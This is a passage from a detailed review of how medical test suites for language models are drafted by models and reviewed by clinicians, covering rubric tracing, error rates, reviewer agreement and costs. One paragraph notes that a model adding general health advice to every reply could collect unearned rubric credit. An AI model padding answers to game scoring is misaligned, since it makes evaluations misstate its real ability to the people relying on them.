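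The current reply would lose even more points under Med Evidence Bench, which scores an item 0 if the answer makes any error that the rubric classes as safety-critical. If the rubric classed the old penalty that way, the reply would score 0 even though its advice is correct.

With a trace, the builder can search for every point that cites 1.4.1 or 1.4.15 and find all four at once, but a clinician has to revise them. NICE says it dropped the fixed sequence because the right order varies from person to person, and that the choice should depend on symptoms, other illnesses, medical history and the patient's preferences. The third point should probably include those factors. The clinician also has to remove the penalty and add points for the MRA and the SGLT2 inhibitor. If each new point is worth 5, the maximum becomes 22, and the old two-drug reply drops from full marks to 12/22, or 0.55.

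No rubric point mentioned the SGLT2 inhibitor, so a search of the old traces would not have found it. Someone has to read the new edition to catch additions like this. Med Evidence Bench's design also lets builders find and re-audit the points that a revision affects, but its developers have not yet tested this on successive editions of a guideline.

### What a trace cannot show

A rubric point can be traced perfectly to its source and still hardly matter. For example, NICE has recommended a yearly flu vaccination for people with heart failure since 2003. A rubric point that rewarded this advice would have an exact passage, edition and date. But it would give credit for something the question didn't ask about, and a model that adds general health advice to every reply would earn that credit each time.

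Tracing rubric points back to their source cannot reveal a recommendation that was never turned into a point. Under the 2018 edition, for example, doctors had to check sodium, potassium and kidney function before starting an ACE inhibitor and again one to two weeks later. None of the four points above covers this, so a reply that never mentions blood tests could still score 1. To find such gaps, a reviewer has to go through the guideline and look for recommendations that have no rubric point.

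The cited passage can also be about a different group of patients. Suppose a rubric point penalises replies that combine an ACE inhibitor with an ARB, and cites NICE's explanation that doctors would not prescribe the two together because the combination adds risk without extra benefit. That explanation comes from the section on mildly reduced ejection fraction, between 41% and 49%, and the woman in the example has an ejection fraction of 40% or less. The penalty may well be medically sound, but this passage does not establish it for her. An applicability check like the one in Med Evidence Bench should catch the mismatch, because the evidence record includes the patient group.

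The check is less reliable when the exception appears elsewhere in the guideline, as with angioedema. NICE also supports withholding a beta-blocker if the heart rate is below 50 beats a minute, but recommendation 1.4.1 in the 2018 edition does not mention heart rate. A reviewer who compared the beta-blocker point only with that recommendation would approve it even for a patient with a heart rate of 44.

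Tracing can also affect what a suite measures. Some points in Med Evidence Bench require the tested model to state the relevant rule and name a source, usually a Chinese guideline, although the prompt only asks for an interpretation of the case. Ten models averaged 0.165 on these points and 0.366 on points about applying the evidence to the patient. A model could reach the right conclusion and still lose marks for citing nothing or for relying on an equivalent international guideline. *An evidence-traceable benchmark* defends the requirement on the grounds that a citation lets a clinician verify the advice. This is a fair reason to want citations, but the prompt should then ask for them.

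A well-sourced point can still be hard to mark. Three senior physicians judged whether one model's answers met 1,296 of the suite's points. They agreed closely on calculations, with kappa (agreement corrected for chance) between 0.92 and 0.94, but less closely on whether an answer had applied the evidence correctly to the patient, with kappa between 0.48 and 0.69.

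## How often are the drafts wrong, and in what ways?

Published estimates of the draft error rate, the share of model-written items that have a defect before clinicians review them, run from about 1% to more than 50%. Some of that range comes from differences between the models, the oldest of which dates from 2023 and the newest from 2026. Much of the rest comes from which kinds of defect the reviewers counted.

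### Six kinds of defect

A draft can contain a claim that is not in its source passage, either in the answer, as in the heart-failure draft that added a beta-blocker "after two weeks", or in the question. Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, examined Icelandic test sets, including one that Gemini 1.5 Pro had written from Wikipedia articles. The model wrote a question from an article about the philosopher Salvör Nordal, asking which married couple had a son called Sigurjón Nordal. The article mentions no Sigurjón, and the stored answer was the philosopher's parents.

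The stored answer can also be wrong even when the question is sound. *VeriMath* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) follows one school mathematics question through several drafts. The question asks where a curve has a slope of −3. The model stored 2 as the answer, but the correct values were about 7.3 and −7.3. The model then rewrote the question and stored 0.5, but the correct values were 4 and −4.

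The next draft stored −4 as the answer but did not exclude 4, so it had more than one right answer. The model finally fixed this by adding the condition that x is negative. In a medical question, the missing condition is more likely to be a fact about the patient, such as a drug she cannot tolerate.

Some questions are impossible for a tested model to answer. For EHRNote-ChatQA, a suite built on hospital discharge summaries, Kim and colleagues asked which sections of a patient's notes supported each answer. Some of these questions were unanswerable because the software that removed personal details from the records had damaged some section headings.

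Other questions have a correct answer that no clinician needs. In *EHRNoteQA*, by Kweon, Kim and colleagues (2024), clinicians removed a question about a patient's symptoms before a wound abscess was diagnosed, because it was not important in that patient's case. They also removed questions phrased in ways no doctor would use, such as one that asked whether "we can conclude" that the patient had a positive urine test.

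The last defect is weak wrong options. If an option contradicts basic medicine or names something that isn't in the record, a model can eliminate it without knowing the answer. But if the options are made more tempting, some may turn out to be true. *Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (2026) describes a test that adds misleading statements to medical questions. Clinicians found a clear falsehood in only 65 of the 89 statements they checked.

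### One in five textbook drafts

The largest count of faulty medical drafts comes from a US National Library of Medicine study by Colelough and colleagues. They had a Llama model write one item from each textbook paragraph, in seven formats that included true/false, multiple choice, lists and short answers. Software discarded malformed output, and reviewers compared the remaining 5,543 items with their source paragraphs. By the paper's count, 1,090 items (19.7%, 95% confidence interval 18.6% to 20.7%) contained a hallucination.

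The definition of hallucination here is much broader than usual. It includes content that is inaccurate, irrelevant or unfaithful to the instructions, as well as made-up content, so a true but irrelevant answer counts the same as an invented drug dose.

The count is also based on flags that reviewers raised, not on a separate verdict for each item. Reviewers could file a dispute, intended for factual errors, or leave feedback. They filed 461 disputes and left feedback 641 times, for a total of 1,102 flags, slightly more than the 1,090 items. Disputes alone would give a rate of 8.3%. The paper describes feedback in one place as a way to report obvious hallucinations and in another as comments only, so it is hard to know how many of the 641 feedback flags marked actual errors.

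The total is uncertain as well. *Overview of the ClinIQLink 2025 Shared Task on Medical Question-Answering* (Colelough, Bartels and Demner-Fushman, 2025) describes the same collection at an earlier date, with 1,062 flagged items set aside and 5,118 verified. If those two groups do not overlap, 17.2% of the items were flagged. According to the paper, the drafting model was Llama 3.3 70B and the reviewers were paid medical students.

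The rates by format are more informative than the overall rate. The number of flags divided by the number of items was 43% for list questions and 32% for multiple choice, but only 10% to 13% for each of the other five formats. A high rate is expected for list questions, because a list is wrong if even one entry is missing or extra. But the pipeline also added "stronger" wrong options to list and multiple-choice questions only, and some of those options may have seemed strong because they were correct.

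Reviewers gave 98.8% of the items the top rating for relevance to general practice. Only 67 items were rated lower, so at least 1,023 of the 1,090 faulty items received the top rating. Relevance ratings are therefore useless for finding errors here. Colelough and colleagues treat the ratings as a measure of plausibility and warn that the drafts nearly always look convincing, but a high relevance rating doesn't quite show that. A reviewer can agree that high blood pressure matters to a family doctor and still see at once that the answer is wrong.

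### Discharge summaries, two years apart

*EHRNoteQA* and its successor come from overlapping teams and use records from the same Boston hospital, so comparing them is a good way to look for progress. For *EHRNoteQA*, GPT-4 used the discharge summaries of 1,000 patients to write one question per patient that a clinician might ask, with a full answer and four wrong options. Three clinicians then revised the drafts. For the successor, Gemini 2.5 Pro used experts' templates to write a chain of about eight questions for each of 1,000 patients.

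| What reviewers did | Kweon and colleagues, GPT-4, 2024 | Kim and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 38 of 1,000 questions (3.8%) | 33 of 1,000 question chains (3.3%) |
| Reworded the question | 206 of 962 (21.4%) | 125 of 8,036 (1.6%) |
| Revised the correct answer | 338 of 962 (35.1%) | 101 of 8,036 (1.3%) |
| Revised a wrong option | 966 of 3,842 (25.1%) | 156 of 32,144 (0.5%) |

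The clinicians changed 35% of GPT-4's answers, either because the answer was inaccurate or incomplete or because they had reworded its question. Even if all 206 rewordings led to a new answer, the clinicians revised another 132 answers (13.7% of all answers) because they were inaccurate or incomplete. The clinicians therefore found between 14% and 35% of the answers faulty.

The later figures are far lower, probably in large part because the model was better and the drafting more careful. But the reviewers' instructions also changed. Kweon and colleagues had clinicians replace wrong options that were too easy to rule out, while the reviewers for Kim and colleagues changed a supposedly wrong option only if it was correct. An absurd option would have counted as a fault in 2024 but not in 2026, so the fall from 25% to 0.5% doesn't show whether Gemini's wrong options were more plausible.

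The amount of checking also differed. In the newer suite, a single reviewer checked each patient's questions, and each reviewer had a heavy load. An unchanged draft could therefore mean that the reviewer found nothing wrong or was too tired to notice errors.

Gemini made more errors when identifying the source of an answer. Each medical question had a companion question asking for the smallest set of note sections that fully supported the answer. Reviewers corrected 425 of the 8,036 stored answers to these companion questions (5.3%), about four times the rate for the medical answers. They also revised 5.2% of the wrong options. If a model is used to record the source of each rubric point, some citations will probably need correcting even when the point is right.

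Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026), in *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records*, used the same Gemini model at Stanford and found many more faults. The patient records were much longer, with a median of 400 notes per patient. A model extracted facts from the notes, then Gemini wrote questions a doctor might ask when admitting the patient, with each answer linked to some of those facts. Fifteen physicians reviewed the 675 drafts against 14 criteria, with two assigned to each draft.

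The two reviewers judged 83.7% of the questions clinically relevant and 73.3% realistically phrased. Of the answers, 92.0% agreed with the patient's chart and 89.8% were complete. About 8% of the answers therefore conflicted with the chart in some way, compared with the 1.3% that the reviewers for Kim and colleagues corrected. The longer records must have made drafting harder, but two reviewers with a detailed checklist would also find more errors, and the two studies don't show how much each contributed.

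Cahoon and colleagues kept 508 of the 675 drafts, or 75%. Their rule was fairly lenient about the answers, since a relevant item stayed if at least one of its two reviewers found nothing missing, invented or irrelevant in its answer. A stricter rule would have accepted fewer of the same drafts.

### What automatic checks let through

Automatic checks should reduce the number of bad drafts that clinicians have to read, but they can catch only the faults that a program or a second prompt can recognise.

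The 50 ethical dilemmas in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* went through unusually heavy checking. Each dilemma has a patient's story, two defensible recommendations and labels showing which values, such as the patient's autonomy, each recommendation promotes or violates. A language model wrote the drafts, and models then checked whether each was clinically plausible, posed a real conflict of values, used a neutral style and offered two credible options. A program tested the labels against four logical rules, and a model checked them again.

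Physicians rejected 60 of the 110 drafts that reached them, or 54.5%. They edited 24 of the 50 they kept, changing a median of 42% of the words, and revised the value labels in 18. At most 26 of the 110 drafts, fewer than one in four, therefore got through without an edit. The task was demanding because a second physician had to approve each dilemma independently and neither recommendation could be plainly better, so the rejection rate would be a poor guide to drafts of simple factual questions.

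The checks also made some drafts worse. In early trials, the drafting model had to address every criticism it received. It over-corrected and removed the clinical detail that made a case specific, so the builders made the criticism optional advice.

*VeriMath* is about school mathematics, but it measures the gap between automatic and expert approval more directly than the medical studies do. Nguyen and colleagues asked two fairly small models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, to write questions for 50 requirements from the Vietnamese curriculum. Each model then verified its own drafts under a different prompt, solving each question, checking the stored answer and sending faulty drafts back for repair. A draft had to pass three checks in a row, with no more than three repairs.

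Each of the two models produced an accepted draft for 47 of the 50 requirements (94%). Mathematics teachers then reviewed 44 items from one model and 39 from the other, without knowing which model had written each item, and passed 56.8% and 56.4% of them, respectively.

The teachers judged about 95% of the items correct, so mathematical errors missed by the verifier don't explain most of the two-fifths of drafts that failed. To pass, an item also had to score at least 4 out of 5 both for matching the requested difficulty and for clarity, and many correct items did not. The teachers' most common specific complaint was an invalid problem statement, which accounted for 14 of 32 error flags. Only two flags were for a wrong answer. A verifier that mainly solves the problem can't easily judge whether the question suits its readers. The medical equivalent would be a question that has a correct answer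 but that no clinician would ask.

Even the 95% figure may be too high. In one published item, the task is to find the equation of a plane, and the option marked correct is 5x − 2y − 3z = 0. Another option, −5x + 2y + 3z = 0, is the same equation with every sign reversed, so it describes the same plane and is also correct. Both reviewers still passed the item as mathematically correct, though they failed it for lack of clarity.

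A newer, different model can check the drafts. For *TAF-MED* (2026), a test of how models respond to people who intend to treat themselves, GPT-5.2 flagged 193 of 550 model-written scenarios, or 35%. The builders and physicians reviewed the flags, then had 91 scenarios revised and 52 regenerated, and dropped the other 50. Every flag led to a change, which suggests that the critic was useful, but we can't tell from this how many faults remained in the 357 unflagged scenarios.

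The Icelandic study offers a rough comparison of drafts with and without human checking. Ingimundarson and colleagues rated fewer than half of a 250-item sample from the unchecked Gemini set as valid. A set that GPT-4o wrote and people corrected did much better, although it still contained errors. The drafting models differed, and spelling and grammar mistakes counted as faults, so human correction probably explains only part of the difference.

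### How often people get it wrong

People write faulty questions too. *Utility of RAND/UCLA appropriateness method in validating multiple-choice questions on ECG* (Kaga, Inaba and colleagues, 2024) reports a review of 100 questions written by two cardiologists with teaching experience. Nine people who regularly work with ECGs, including five cardiologists, an emergency physician and a paramedic, answered and rated the questions, then discussed the results. They decided that 21 questions needed revision and two needed to be rewritten from scratch.

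The most common reason, in 13 of the 23, was that more than one option could be right. In one question the cardiologists had intended the answer to be angina brought on by exertion, but the ECG also fitted a heart attack. In another the stored answer was ventricular fibrillation, and five of the nine panellists chose ventricular tachycardia. Both are dangerous rhythms, but they are different diagnoses. The panel had rated that second question as appropriate before anybody discussed it. (The questions came from a pool for online lectures, so a national examination would probably have fewer faults.)

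Even in examinations written by teachers, the share of questions counted as flawed depends heavily on the definition of a flaw. Rush, Rankin and White (2016), in *The impact of item-writing flaws and item complexity on examination item difficulty*, assessed 1,925 questions that 50 teachers had written for veterinary students. Only 28.8% had none of the 14 flaws on their list. The most common flaw was awkward construction. Among the multiple-choice questions, 22.9% had implausible wrong options, and in 20.6% the longest option was the right one, which can help a student guess correctly without knowing any medicine.

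Although 71% of the questions in the examinations Rush and colleagues studied had style faults, only about 1.3% had faults in the answer key. They excluded 20 questions because more than one option was correct and five because none was.

Comparing a model's error rate with a human rate from another study is risky because the two may count different things. For example, GPT-4's 25% looks close to the veterinary teachers' 22.9%, but the first is the share of wrong answer options that were revised, and the second is a share of questions. With four options per question, GPT-4's weak options could have affected many more than a quarter of its questions.

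Direct comparisons of human and model drafts are more useful, but their results differ. The physicians who reviewed *LiveClin* passed about the same share of human-written and model-written questions, while the medical students in *RealMedQA* clearly outperformed GPT-3.5 Turbo. The two studies used models more than a generation apart and gave them different tasks. On this evidence, a strong model with a good drafting process can match physicians on some kinds of question, but not all.

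### Why the rates cannot be averaged

The table sets out five of the rates with what each one measures.

| Study | Drafting model | What counted as a fault | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colelough and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | A reviewer's flag of either kind | 19.7% of items |
| Kweon and colleagues | GPT-4 | A revision to the answer, including after rewording | 35.1% of answers |
| Kim and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | A correction to the answer by a single reviewer | 1.3% of answers |
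| Cahoon and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | A conflict between the answer and the patient's chart | 8.0% of answers |
| *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* | A language model with automatic refinement | Rejection during review by two physicians | 54.5% of drafts |

An average of these numbers would not describe any particular model or task. Even within one study, the error rate depends on whether answers or chains of questions are counted. The 101 corrected answers in EHRNote-ChatQA are 1.3% of all the answers, but they would affect 10.4% of the 967 chains if each fell in a different patient's chain. The rate per chain matters more to a builder who scores a chain as correct only when every answer in it is correct.

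Some rates also don't measure how often drafts are wrong, because the worst drafts had already been removed. The 85% validity rate for *YourBench* applies to questions that had passed its quotation check. Clinicians reviewing the finished *ObGynLongBench* suite found 98 of 100 sampled questions clear and clinically meaningful and two ambiguous. The estimate of wrong answers in MedCalc-Bench also describes a finished suite.

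A paper can also misdescribe another paper's figures. Colelough and colleagues cite *RealMedQA* as an example of automatic generation in which clinicians accepted 19% of 1,200 pairs, but medical students had written two-thirds of those questions.

Results from the wider literature are also hard to combine. *Generation of Case-Based Materials Using Large Language Models in Health Professions Education* (Zouakia, Szymczak and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 72 studies of model-written cases and questions for teaching. One study reported a mean accuracy of 4.45 out of 5, another found that 80% of items met its accuracy criteria, and a third reported scores between 9.59 and 10 out of 10. Twenty-two of the studies evaluated ten outputs or fewer.

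The recurring defects in that review are ambiguous or incorrect answers, clues that give the answer away, and questions that only test recall. In 59 of the 72 studies, however, the model worked from a prompt alone, with no textbook chapter, guideline or earlier case. Those studies' error rates don't transfer to drafts written from a source passage, because the passage gives the model the facts.

Most of this evidence also comes from older models. Zouakia and colleagues searched as late as May 2026 but found 40 studies that used GPT-4 models, 21 that used GPT-3.5 and only two that used GPT-5. Even the two medical suites drafted by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which appeared in 2026, used a model from 2025.

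*A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives one of the few rates for a 2026 drafting model. The team used ByteDance's Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro to turn American cancer guidelines into 1,586 items. The model classified pages, linked recommendations to evidence and drafted parts of a decision graph, and ordinary programs assembled the questions. On 35.7% of the items, none of the nine tested models answered correctly, so many of the stored answers may have been wrong.

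An audit of 80 of those unsolved items mostly removed that suspicion. Both reviewers judged the stored answer wrong in two items, and only one did in another. Wrong stored answers should be more common among unsolved items than among the rest, because a model that answers correctly is marked wrong when the stored answer is wrong. The rate across all the guideline items is therefore probably lower. With only 80 items audited, though, the true share among the unsolved items could be as high as about 10%.

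The audit is less reassuring about the 920 of 1,586 items in which the guideline allows at least two treatments and the tested model has to choose the one that suits the patient. For example, the guideline permits either FOLFOX or CAPOX chemotherapy after surgery for stage III colon cancer. If the question leaves out the detail that favours one of them, a reviewer can truthfully confirm that the stored answer is correct, but a tested model that chooses the other will be marked wrong.

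## How do clinicians review drafts, how far do they agree, and what does it cost?

Most test suite builders have each draft reviewed by a single clinician, by two clinicians working independently with someone to settle disagreements, or in a series of stages where later reviewers check the work of earlier ones.

### One reader or two

A single reviewer is the cheapest option. One volunteer physician with 15 years of experience read a quarter of the drafted dialogues for *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), which tests models that help doctors during consultations. She looked for medical contradictions and for scenes that would not happen in practice. One experienced reader can remove absurd cases, but nobody knows how many faults she missed, and no colleague questioned her view of good practice.

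A first review can miss many errors. *MedPRMBench* (2026) tests whether models can find wrong steps in medical reasoning. Physicians reviewed each record once, and then a second checker, nearly always a different person, reviewed it again. The second checkers corrected 2,735 of 15,982 records (17.1%). A final spot check of 504 records found no more errors, which would put the remaining error rate below about 1% if the final reviewers were as careful as the second checkers.

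*Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) had medical experts look for errors in 834 sections of chatbot answers. Working alone, the experts found errors in 65% of the sections, and they found errors in another 20% after reading other people's comments. They may have reported some of these later errors only because of the comments, but if all the errors were real, the first reading missed about a quarter of the faulty sections.

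When two clinicians review an item, the builders need a rule for combining their verdicts. For *MedErrBench* (2026), a test of error detection in English, Chinese and Arabic, two clinicians independently reviewed every item, and the team revised any item in which either found a substantive problem. Cahoon and colleagues were more lenient with their hospital-record questions and kept a relevant one if either reviewer was satisfied with the answer. The *MedErrBench* rule catches more errors but leads to some unnecessary edits.

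The second reviewer can also answer the question instead of reading the stored answer. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a model from the Russian company Yandex, describes medical and legal tests made this way. One expert writes a question and its answer, a second answers it without seeing the first answer, and a third examines any disagreement. This is a good way to find wrong answers and ambiguous questions, but it takes longer than reading the stored answer and suits only questions with a short, definite answer.

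Two physicians can approve the same case and still disagree on its details. The second physician who reviewed the ethical dilemmas in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* could only approve or reject a case, and did not see the first reviewer's edits or decision. Eight physicians who had helped to build or approve the suite later labelled the 50 finished cases again, with at least two labelling each case. On average, two physicians agreed on 59% of the labels. Most of the disagreements (83%) were about whether a recommendation affected a value such as autonomy at all, and the rest were about whether it promoted or violated that value.

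### Review in stages

*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) used a staged review for 100 tasks that a model has to carry out in an electronic patient record. A physician first works through a checklist covering the task's clarity, medical accuracy, marking points and match with the patient's record. A model then turns the physician's comments into edits. Physicians see the text before and after each edit and accept or reject the change. The cycle repeats until they have accepted every change.

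With this process, physicians don't have to rewrite anything themselves. It also records the comment and reason behind each edit, which are needed to trace a rubric point in full. But if the first reviewer misses a fault, no edit is made, and nothing in the later rounds draws attention to it.

The most fully documented staged review is that of *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench built from 79 of its patient conversations. Translation alone would not have been enough. For example, one original rubric, for a Brazilian Portuguese conversation about chest pain, rewards answers that give Brazil's emergency numbers, but a patient in Japan has to call 119.

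GPT-5.5 translated everything into Japanese. It then searched the web and proposed a version of each rubric point adapted to Japan, with sources. One specialist per case chose between the plain translation and the adapted version, or rewrote or deleted the point. Two other physicians then reviewed the result without knowing which wording came from the model. The research team, led by its physician members, resolved anything either reviewer had flagged.

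| Specialist's choice | Share of the 1,030 rubric points | Flagged by at least one later reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted the model's proposal | 80.7% | 5.0% (41 of 825) |
| Kept the raw translation | 14.5% | 14.1% (21 of 149) |
| Rewrote the point | 4.4% | 6.7% (3 of 45) |

The 80.7% adoption rate overstates the model's contribution, because 126 of the 831 adopted proposals were identical to the plain translation. The specialist approved a proposal that differed from the plain translation for 68% of all the points.

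The flag rates also don't show that the model wrote better rubric points than the specialists. Specialists rewrote only 45 points, so the true flag rate for their rewrites could be anywhere from about 2% to 18%, and the reviewers saw only those model proposals that a specialist had already accepted. The higher rate for raw translations is firmer evidence that translation alone was the weakest option.

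About a third of the flagged problems came from the original HealthBench rubrics. In one conversation, a breastfeeding woman who takes the antidepressant sertraline asks how to time her dose to feel less groggy. The rubric deducted 10 points for advice to skip or split doses without consulting a psychiatrist, but also awarded 7 points for the same advice. GPT-5.5 translated both criteria and flagged the conflict, but the specialist adopted them anyway. A later reviewer objected that stopping an antidepressant without advice risks withdrawal and relapse, and the team replaced the 7-point award with a 10-point penalty.

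The physicians also removed duplicates, such as penalties for leaving out advice that another point already rewarded. Hisada and colleagues conclude that pruning, splitting and reweighting rubric points depend on specialists. Their experiment did not test this fairly because the prompt barred the model from deleting, merging, splitting or reweighting points. The model could still flag such problems for a human, but it flagged only five cases in total.

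### Why 94% agreement can give a kappa of zero

The two later reviewers in the Japanese study gave the same rating to 93.7% of the rubric points, yet their kappa was close to zero. Kappa compares the agreement between two reviewers with the agreement they would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the level of agreement expected if each reviewer passed the same share of drafts but picked them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

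The first column of the table approximates the Japanese review. It treats every rating as a pass or a flag and splits the disagreements evenly between the two reviewers, because the published totals don't show who raised which flag. The second column is invented. It has the same number of disagreements, but half of the points fail.

| | Nearly all points pass | Half the points pass |
|---|---|---|
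| Both reviewers pass the point | 955 | 478 |
| Only the first reviewer flags it | 32 | 32 |
| Only the second reviewer flags it | 32 | 32 |
| Both reviewers flag it | 1 | 478 |
| Observed agreement | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| Chance agreement | 93.7% | 50.0% |
| Kappa | 0.00 | 0.87 |

In the first column, each reviewer passes 987 of 1,020 points, or 96.76%. Two people who passed that share at random would agree on 0.9676² + 0.0324² = 93.7% of the points, and the real reviewers, who disagree on 64 points, agree no more often than that. In the second column, chance would produce agreement on only half of the points, so with the same 64 disagreements the reviewers agree far more often than chance.

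Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, it becomes noticeable once more than about 60% of items fall into one category. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* includes an example in which agreement is high and kappa is negative. Nearly every review of finished drafts is at risk of this paradox, because builders hope most drafts will pass.

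One alternative is Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and is less sensitive to lopsided data. It gives 0.93 for the first column. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that AC1 and kappa values are not comparable, so the usual labels for kappa, such as "substantial", do not apply to AC1. An AC1 of 0.93 also does not show that the reviewers flagged almost none of the same points. The simplest solution is to publish the four counts.

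Hisada and colleagues take the high raw agreement as a sign that the specialists had left few faults, which is plausible. But if two people look for the same faults and find different ones, a third person would probably find more. Each reviewer was allotted 15 minutes per case to check about 13 rubric points and mark a model's answer, or just over a minute per point for both jobs. However, many of the flags concerned wording, weights or structure, and physicians can reasonably differ about those.

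Measured agreement can depend heavily on the choice of statistic. When Colelough and colleagues had reviewers rate the relevance of textbook items, two reviewers disagreed on only 72 of 2,501 items. The paper reports a weighted kappa of 0.94 for these ratings, but a Fleiss' kappa, a version for several raters, of 0.015. For ratings of whether the items were valid, the weighted kappa was 0.92, the only one of these figures given in the abstract, and the Fleiss' kappa was 0.23.

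### Why physicians disagree about answers

Physicians agree less often when they mark a model's answers. The reviewers in the Japanese study agreed on 75.6% of decisions about whether an answer met a rubric point, with a kappa of 0.51. About half of the answers met the point, so the kappa paradox does not explain the kappa value.

The largest study of such disagreement, *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026), analysed 60,896 yes-or-no judgments by 186 physicians, taken from HealthBench's marking data. Physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, where a case is one rubric point applied to one answer. Since they passed 77% of the answers overall, this corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.36.

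Differences in how strictly physicians mark explain little of the disagreement. Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in marks, and differences between rubric points for 15.8%. The other 81.8% came from the particular case or from chance. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven most unusual markers, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points. No two medical specialties differed reliably in how much disagreement their cases caused.

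Missing information did make a difference. In a separate exercise, physicians had labelled some of the conversations by whether they lacked context or were ambiguously phrased, and by whether the medicine itself was uncertain.

| Conversation | Cases with disagreement |
|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% |
| Only real medical uncertainty | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 28.0% |

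Missing context or unclear phrasing more than doubled the odds that physicians disagreed (odds ratio 2.55), while real medical uncertainty had no detectable effect (1.01). The second result is surprising, but one possible reason is that a rubric point can require the answer to mention that the evidence is unsettled, and physicians can easily agree on whether it does.

Builders can apply this by putting the missing facts into the question. The good heart-failure draft, for example, states that the woman takes no medicines and has no reason to avoid any heart drug. But the gain may be modest, because these labels explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

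Most of the disagreement therefore has no known cause. Physicians split most often over borderline answers, partly because an answer can only count as borderline if its marks are mixed. In 94.1% of cases only two physicians marked the answer, and no physician marked the same case twice, so Borgohain and Mariathas couldn't tell whether the physicians held different views or would have changed their own marks on another day.

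*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* reports closer agreement, with an average kappa of 0.81 among three physicians. Each rubric point describes a single behaviour, which probably helped. The comparison is loose, though, because these physicians marked answers from only one model and worked on different medical tasks.

### RealMedQA's blinded comparison

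Few studies have reviewed human and model drafts in the same way and also reported the cost. Kell and colleagues did both for *RealMedQA*. The model was GPT-3.5 Turbo and the prices date from 2023, so the method is now more useful than the cost totals.

Six people, ranging from first-year medical students to doctors in their first year after graduation, wrote questions for the recommendations. Four of them later reviewed 200 human-written and 100 model-written pairs each, without knowing the source of any pair, and none reviewed their own questions. After a pilot, Kell and colleagues revised the instructions to reduce disagreements.

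The reviewers decided whether a doctor would ask the question in practice and whether the recommendation answered it. They could reply "completely", "partially" or "not at all" to each, and a question-recommendation pair counted as "ideal" only if both replies were "completely".

By that standard, the yield was 22% for the students (178 of 800) and 13% for the model (52 of 400). The 19% that Colelough and colleagues quote combines the two. Most of the reviewers were students, so the figure doesn't show what practising clinicians would accept.

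Two reviewers also rated the same 50 human-written and 50 model-written pairs. The table gives their agreement (kappa), first with all three replies separate and then with "partially" and "not at all" combined.

| What the reviewers judged | Pairs written by | Kappa, three replies | Kappa, two replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would a doctor ask this? | Students | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Would a doctor ask this? | GPT-3.5 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
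| Does the recommendation answer it? | Students | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Does the recommendation answer it? | GPT-3.5 | 0.24 | 0.22 |

The reviewers agreed fairly well on which questions were realistic. They agreed much less on whether the recommendation answered them, even though they had its text to refer to. Some questions need more information than a two-sentence recommendation contains, and people differ on what counts as answering "completely". The paper gives no raw agreement rates, so the kappa paradox could account for part of the low figures. The sample was also small, at 50 pairs.

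This disagreement matters for the yields because every ideal pair had to pass the "answered" test, which usually only one person applied. Different reviewers would probably have chosen a noticeably different set of ideal pairs. The reviewers were blinded, though, so they are unlikely to have marked the model down just because it was a model.

### What a usable item costs

Builders pay to draft and check every item, including the ones they throw away. The cost of each item they keep is therefore

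cost per usable item = (drafting cost + checking cost) / yield

In *RealMedQA*, the students' wages came to $2.55 per drafted pair. GPT-3.5 wrote about 100,000 pairs for $14, or roughly a hundredth of a cent each. Checking cost $1.21 per pair for both. Using the unrounded yields,

- students: ($2.55 + $1.21) / 0.2225 = $16.90, or about $17
- GPT-3.5: ($0.00 + $1.21) / 0.13 = $9.31, or about $9

Nearly all of the $9 went to checking, because reviewers had to read almost eight model-written pairs for each one they kept. The paper's discussion section gives $12 for the model, which does not match its table.

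The model came out cheaper only because checking cost so little. If the yields and the students' drafting cost stayed the same, the two totals would be equal at a checking cost of about $3.60 per pair. Physicians cost more than students, and at $100 an hour, $3.60 pays for just over two minutes. If physicians had taken longer than that to check each pair, GPT-3.5's usable pairs would have cost more than the students'.

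Newer models raise the yield. When model drafts have about the same yield as human drafts, as in *LiveClin*, and cost the same to check, the builder keeps all the savings on drafting.

The cost of checking varies widely with what the reviewer has to read. Colelough and colleagues put it at $0.68 per item, or about two minutes of work at their rate of $20 an hour. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), 20 clinicians spent 919 hours producing 3,108 accepted rubrics for judging clinical notes, or 17.7 minutes per rubric. At $100 an hour, each rubric cost about $29.50. OpenAI's o3 wrote rubrics for $0.02 each, less than a thousandth of that, but these were unchecked drafts that a clinician would still have to read.

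Better drafts may not make clinicians' review any faster. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed 24 model-drafted patient reports and rated them about as good as their own work. The review took as long as before because they still had to check everything. The study is small, and doctors may check a report about a real patient more carefully than a test question. If the result holds for test items, a better model would lower the cost per accepted item because more drafts would pass review, but each draft would take just as long to check.

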